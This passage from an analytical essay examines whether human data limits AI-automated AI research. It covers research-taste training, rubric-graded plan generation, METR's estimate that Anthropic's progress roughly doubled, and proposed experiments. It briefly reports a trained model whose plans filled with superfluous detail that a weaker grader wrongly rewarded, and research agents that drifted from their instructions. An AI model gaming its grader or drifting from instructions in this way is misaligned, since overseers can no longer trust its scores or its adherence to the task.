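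A model could also predict citations from a laboratory's reputation or a topic's popularity. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic and, separately, papers on similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, which makes those explanations less likely but doesn't show that the most cited paper had the best idea.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train a model that proposes follow-up research. Each proposal's reward depended on how many others in its batch it beat. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of comparisons. The figure was 73.0% when the judge used in training had not itself been trained on citations, so most of the apparent gain came from training with an ordinary AI judge. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so the frontier models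 could have made the same mistake as the reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

Citations would also be of little use for judging new ideas during a software intelligence explosion. They take months or years to accumulate, and an AI company may publish nothing. The company could instead record which ideas it adopted in later training runs. That signal would arrive sooner, but it would reflect the judgment of whoever chose the ideas. If the AI chose them, training on that signal could reinforce the AI's own mistakes.

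A finished paper also shows what a sensible plan for the research might have looked like. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric of ten features of a good plan from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. They then trained a second model to write plans for these goals, using a frozen copy of that model to grade each plan against the rubric. The copy was no more capable than the model it graded, but it had the rubric, which made grading easier than planning.

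Human experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 before training. They found the trained model's plans more thorough but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility in only 36% of comparisons. A rubric based on one paper may also penalise a better approach that the paper's authors never considered.

The grader became less reliable as training went on. Its scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The plans were filling up with superfluous details, which the weaker grader seems to have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues used the stronger model to decide when to stop training. They note that a company training a frontier model would have no stronger model to use and would need human experts instead. Human judgment could therefore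 matter most at the frontier, even if AI wrote and applied all the rubrics.

### Taste that goes out of date

All of these methods train on past research, so the resulting taste may not stay useful for long. A commenter in an online discussion of the AI Futures Model describes taste as a stock that researchers build up by running experiments or learning from people who have. It loses value as the field moves on, because rules of thumb from old methods apply less well to new ones. On this view, reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give AI a large one-time boost that would then fade.

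In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's research taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, measured across human researchers. That number is based on how fast AI crossed the human range on other measures. The model doesn't take into account how many experiments the AI has learned from, or how long ago.

The model also extends the scale of human research taste far beyond any human. A researcher about three standard deviations above the median has a taste of 3.7, so the same pattern gives around 50 at nine standard deviations, though the model slows this growth as taste approaches an upper limit. Results from a survey of 12 people fit the pattern within the human range, but no survey can show whether experiments 50 times as valuable exist.

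A small calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Let T be taste and X the rate of experiments, so that research advances at a speed of T × X, leaving diminishing returns aside. Suppose each experiment adds an amount a to taste, and each unit of research progress removes a fraction d of it. Then

dT/dt = aX − d × (T × X) × T = X × (a − d × T²)

Taste stops rising when it reaches √(a/d). Running experiments faster gets the AI to that level sooner but doesn't raise the level, because faster research also makes old lessons obsolete sooner. To double its taste, the AI would have to learn four times as much from each experiment, or learn lessons that last four times as long.

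The two views are compatible if greater effective compute helps AI learn more from each experiment, but the benefit would be smaller than in the AI Futures Model. In that model's December median, a tenfold gain in software makes taste about 1.8 times better. If the same gain instead made learning from experiments 1.8 times better, taste would eventually become only 1.3 times better. Taste alone would then be much less likely to make progress accelerate.

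Nobody has measured a or d, and the evidence on how quickly taste ages is mixed. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same training as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. GPT-3.5's knowledge of research ended in 2021, which may have held it back, but it was also a weaker model. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on papers from 2024 and earlier, and it did just as well on papers from 2025, which is some evidence that taste lasts. That test covers at most about a year of change at a human pace, and an intelligence explosion could pack many years of change into the same period.

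### Small experiments and research programmes

The newest tests try to measure taste separately from coding skill. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, one AI acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words, while another writes the code. A monitor first checks that the description leaves no research decisions to the coder. In one example, the researcher selects training text in several languages for a model whose training program it can't change. The researcher begins with a balanced, unfiltered selection as a baseline for later experiments.

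A task like this has a measurable result, so a company could use it for training as well as testing. The same is true of the verifiable tasks on which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in P-Zero Research's preliminary results. Those tasks test tactical taste, because someone has already decided what the experiments are for.

In a broader test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

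The agents misjudged what would count as publishable research and responded unimaginatively to flaws in a design. They were also bad at abandoning dead ends and managing their resources, and they drifted away from their instructions. Two projects are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a suggestion in the AI Futures Model discussion that models from around 2024 already had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top university. Wen and colleagues' results support that suggestion when the task is choosing between two described methods, but a PhD student also has to carry a project through.

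Researchers have trained models to rank competing methods for a given goal without using human ratings of ideas. Reinforcement learning on real experiments has also improved the average proposal, though not the best one. In every case, people supplied the goal, either as a set of benchmarks or as starting code with a score to improve. No one has shown that the same training teaches a model to choose a research programme, for example by deciding which problem should get a year's use of a company's chips.

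An intelligence explosion might not require much of that skill at first. A company could set one goal, such as better predictions from the same compute, and let AI rank and run small experiments towards it. The AI would still have to give up on failing lines of work and ration its chips over months. The agents in the six-day test did both badly, even though people had chosen their research questions.

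## Observations that would tell the views apart

How fast an AI company improves its models once AI does much of its research is more direct evidence about an intelligence explosion than any test of a single model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gives one outside estimate of that speed, the doubling at Anthropic mentioned earlier. All four views of data are consistent with that finding, so telling them apart will take more specific measurements.

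### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which also includes measures of reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each domain.

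The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

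The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and even those are becoming less informative because Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in measuring public models' abilities relevant to AI research.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but some researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

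*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it said this information could speed up other developers. Without the redacted material, outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at human data, or whether Anthropic avoided a shortage of human data only by buying more.

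### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

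In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Others think the observed pace was already enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, reads it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version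 of Anthropic's report.

Whether Anthropic observed the acceleration or only expects it matters for the argument about data. A forecast of faster progress can't be used as evidence that training material will keep up, because the forecast already assumes this.

### Why a faster pace fits every view

Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to build training environments for, so progress on them could double even if AI still needed people to teach it everything else. That would fit Reed's view, and Davidson expects data shortages only to make progress slower than it would otherwise have been.

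Anthropic may also have bought much more human data over the same period. It reportedly discussed spending $1 billion or more on environments over almost exactly the year in which METR measured the acceleration. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but the effects of AI and human data are hard to separate if, for example, an expert writes one scenario and AI turns it into a hundred tasks.

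There is a similar dispute about compute. METR's confidence concerns growth in training compute, but companies also need compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

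After he accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

Faster researchers could equally give a company a reason to buy more human data. Suppose software progress is also proportional to the supply of human data raised to a power w, and that this supply triples relative to the earlier trend. Software progress then speeds up by 12% if w is 0.1 and by 73% if w is 0.5.

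Cotra's estimate of how much AI helps each researcher doesn't include data either. She reasons that if overall progress doubles without faster growth in training compute, software progress must have sped up about two- to threefold. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become about four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate. But if a large purchase of environments contributed to the progress, a smaller gain in labour productivity would be enough to explain it.

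### Five measurements

The predictions below follow from the assumptions behind each view, and the forecasters might word them differently.

| Measurement | No separate input | Supplied by AI early | A drag | A hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per useful environment | Fall about as fast as research speeds up | Approach zero soon after AI automates coding, even for research taste | Fall, but each environment takes more compute | Fall for coding, hardly change for most other work |
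| Share of training signal made without people | No prediction, as long as the total keeps up | Most of it, soon after AI automates coding | Nearly all of it once AI passes human experts | High for coding, low elsewhere |
| Progress with human data held fixed | Little change, if AI can make the missing data | Slower until AI automates coding, then little change | Up to about half as fast, but still accelerating | Test scores keep rising while skill at outside work stalls |
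| Performance on techniques absent from human writing | About as good as on familiar ones | A gap that closes once AI builds practice tasks | A clear gap until AI learns efficiently | A gap that reading alone can't close |
| Gains in domains with no purpose-built environments | Grow with effective compute | Substantial, because general skills carry over | Small at first, large once AI learns efficiently | Close to none |

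The first measurement should count only environments that improve a model. Suppose people spend 500 hours helping to make 1,000 environments, and 400 of them are useful. That is 1.25 human hours per useful environment. If AI then produces 10,000 environments with the same 500 hours of human help, but only 400 are useful, the figure is still 1.25 hours.

The second depends heavily on what counts as human, because people and AI often share the work on a single environment. A company could record separately who supplied the starting material, the task, the solution and the grader. If people still supply the starting material for every environment, AI may be getting more use out of human data without replacing it.

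The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to the third measurement, because competitors keep finding better algorithms for a fixed dataset, but that dataset is ordinary text rather than purchased demonstrations and tasks. In a more relevant test, a company would stop buying demonstrations and tasks for one model line for six months while its researchers kept working on algorithms and AI-made data. Comparing that line with a second one that kept its usual purchases would show how much progress the first had lost.

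The last measurement is hard for outsiders to make because they usually don't know which domains a company has built environments for. A model might improve at insurance work because its general reasoning got better, or because the company bought 5,000 insurance tasks. The company could find out which by choosing several domains in advance, keeping all tasks built for them out of training, and testing each new model in those domains.

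### Human-built and AI-built environments at equal compute

Wei and colleagues have run one version of this experiment for bug fixing, and the AI-made tasks worked better. The same comparison would be more informative about takeoff if it were run in a field with few existing environments and no agreed way to grade the work.

Two such fields a company could use are planning machine learning experiments, which matters for the speed of an intelligence explosion, and preparing a firm's accounts, which would test Reed's claim about work outside AI. Bug fixing could serve as a reference point, since the likely result is known.

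The company would start with identical copies of one model and give each copy 1,000 environments per field:

- One group gets environments that experts and engineers built without AI.
- Another gets environments that AI built from the same reference documents, with nobody to consult.
- A third gets environments that AI expanded from 50 scenarios written by experts.
- The control group gets more environments of kinds the model has already practised on.

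The control shows how much a model improves from further reinforcement learning alone. The group with expert scenarios matters because purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human-made data, as Forethought's essay points out. If 50 scenarios give AI-built tasks most of their value, a company still needs experts, but very little of their time.

All groups should have the same total compute, including whatever AI uses to build, check and repair its environments. If that work takes 20% of the compute, the model gets 20% less training. Leaving it out of the total would make AI-built data look better than it is.

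Five passes over 1,000 tasks would cost about $130,000 to $180,000, at the token counts Xiaomi reported and a price of $15 per million tokens. Human-built tasks, at the usual $200 to $2,000 each, would add $200,000 to $2 million per field. Any large AI company could afford this, and a well-funded research institute probably could with a smaller model.

The final test should use real work that neither the experts nor the AI helped create, and experts should grade the results without knowing which model produced them. With 400 test tasks and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about seven percentage points. The company would also need to repeat each training run, because two runs on the same tasks can produce different results.

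If AI 2027 is right, the AI-built group might lose with today's models, but its disadvantage should shrink quickly as models improve. Davidson would expect AI to match the experts eventually, but to need more compute to do so. If Reed is right, AI-built environments should work well for bug fixing and badly for accounting, and making ten times as many shouldn't help much.

One round of the experiment can't show how fast the disadvantage of AI-built environments is shrinking. Suppose accounting environments built by this year's model produce 60% of the gain that human-built ones do. If those built by next year's model produce 90%, experts may soon have little left to add. If the figure stays at 60% even though the new model is much better at coding, better coding doesn't close the gap.

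Several things could distort the result. The AI that builds the environments may have learned accounting from data the company bought earlier, so its success would depend partly on the experts it seems to replace. The company could reduce this problem by choosing a field it has never bought data for. Contractors might secretly use AI to write their tasks, which would make the two groups of tasks too similar. AI can also match the difficulty of its tasks to the model being trained more precisely than experts usually can, so before training, the company should select tasks from both groups that the model solves about equally often.

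### A new method with few documents

An experiment could also test Davidson's paradigm tax on newly invented techniques. An AI company could remove every trace of one of its own unpublished training methods from a model's training data. An outside group could use a method published after the model's training data ends. In either case, the experimenters would first have to confirm that the model can't describe the method when asked.

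The model would then read one paper about the method and try to use it. It might have to find good settings with limited compute, fix a faulty implementation, or predict which of two changes would help. The control would be a familiar method of similar complexity, with the same kinds of tasks and one paper to read, so the main difference would be how much human writing about each method the model had already seen.

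A new method may simply be harder to use, so experienced researchers should attempt the same tasks without AI. If M is the model's success rate and H is theirs, then

paradigm tax = (M_old − M_new) − (H_old − H_new)

Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of tasks with the old method and 50% with the new one, while the researchers succeed on 70% and 60%. The model's success rate falls by 30 percentage points and the researchers' by 10, so the tax is 20 points.

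The next step is to test what removes it. One copy of the model could train on thousands of AI-written tutorials and worked examples, while another practises in AI-built environments with the same total compute. At $15 per million tokens, writing a million 2,000-token documents would cost only $30,000. Finding out what to put in them could cost far more, because good advice about a training method comes from many runs with it.

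The AI Futures Model implies that there should be no tax, because in it research taste depends only on effective compute. Under AI 2027's assumptions, practice environments should remove the tax quickly. Davidson expects the tax to be substantial at first and to shrink as AI learns more efficiently. The experiment is a weaker test of Reed's position, because an AI can practise with a new training method inside a data centre. Still, a model that recovered only through practice would fit his view that reading is a poor substitute for experience.

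The company could then repeat the experiment with a second unpublished method that builds on the first. If AI needs about as much compute to master the second as the first, that supports Davidson's claim that the handicap is roughly equal at every step. If the second takes much more, the handicap is growing. Two methods wouldn't be enough to settle the question, but they would test an assumption that is now supported almost entirely by argument.

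Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished research ideas is similar to part of this design, but it measured whether a model could judge a new idea from a description, not whether the model could learn to use the idea.

The choice of method could easily bias the experiment, because a method built from familiar parts would show little tax. A company's best unpublished methods may also be unusually simple, since simple methods are easier to adopt. Testing several methods that outside researchers had ranked by unfamiliarity would show whether the tax rises with novelty.

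### Figures only the labs hold

Outsiders could run small versions of both experiments, but they can't measure what happens inside a leading company. Only the companies know how many hours experts spend on each kind of environment, how many environments they discard, and how much the remaining ones improve a model. They also know which parts of a task came from AI and which domains their training covered. Suppliers see their own part of this work, but they usually don't know whether the data helped.

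METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside group can examine such records, though little of what it sees may reach the public. METR saw data on reinforcement learning, but the published assessment doesn't break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training. Access can also change during an assessment, as when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

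Companies could publish some of the missing figures without helping competitors much. For example, a company could report its human hours per useful environment as an index, set to 100 for January 2026 and updated every quarter, with separate figures for coding, AI research and other work. The index would not reveal any tasks or training methods. If it fell to 5 for coding but only to 80 for AI research, that would suggest that AI had taken over the engineering but not the judgment.
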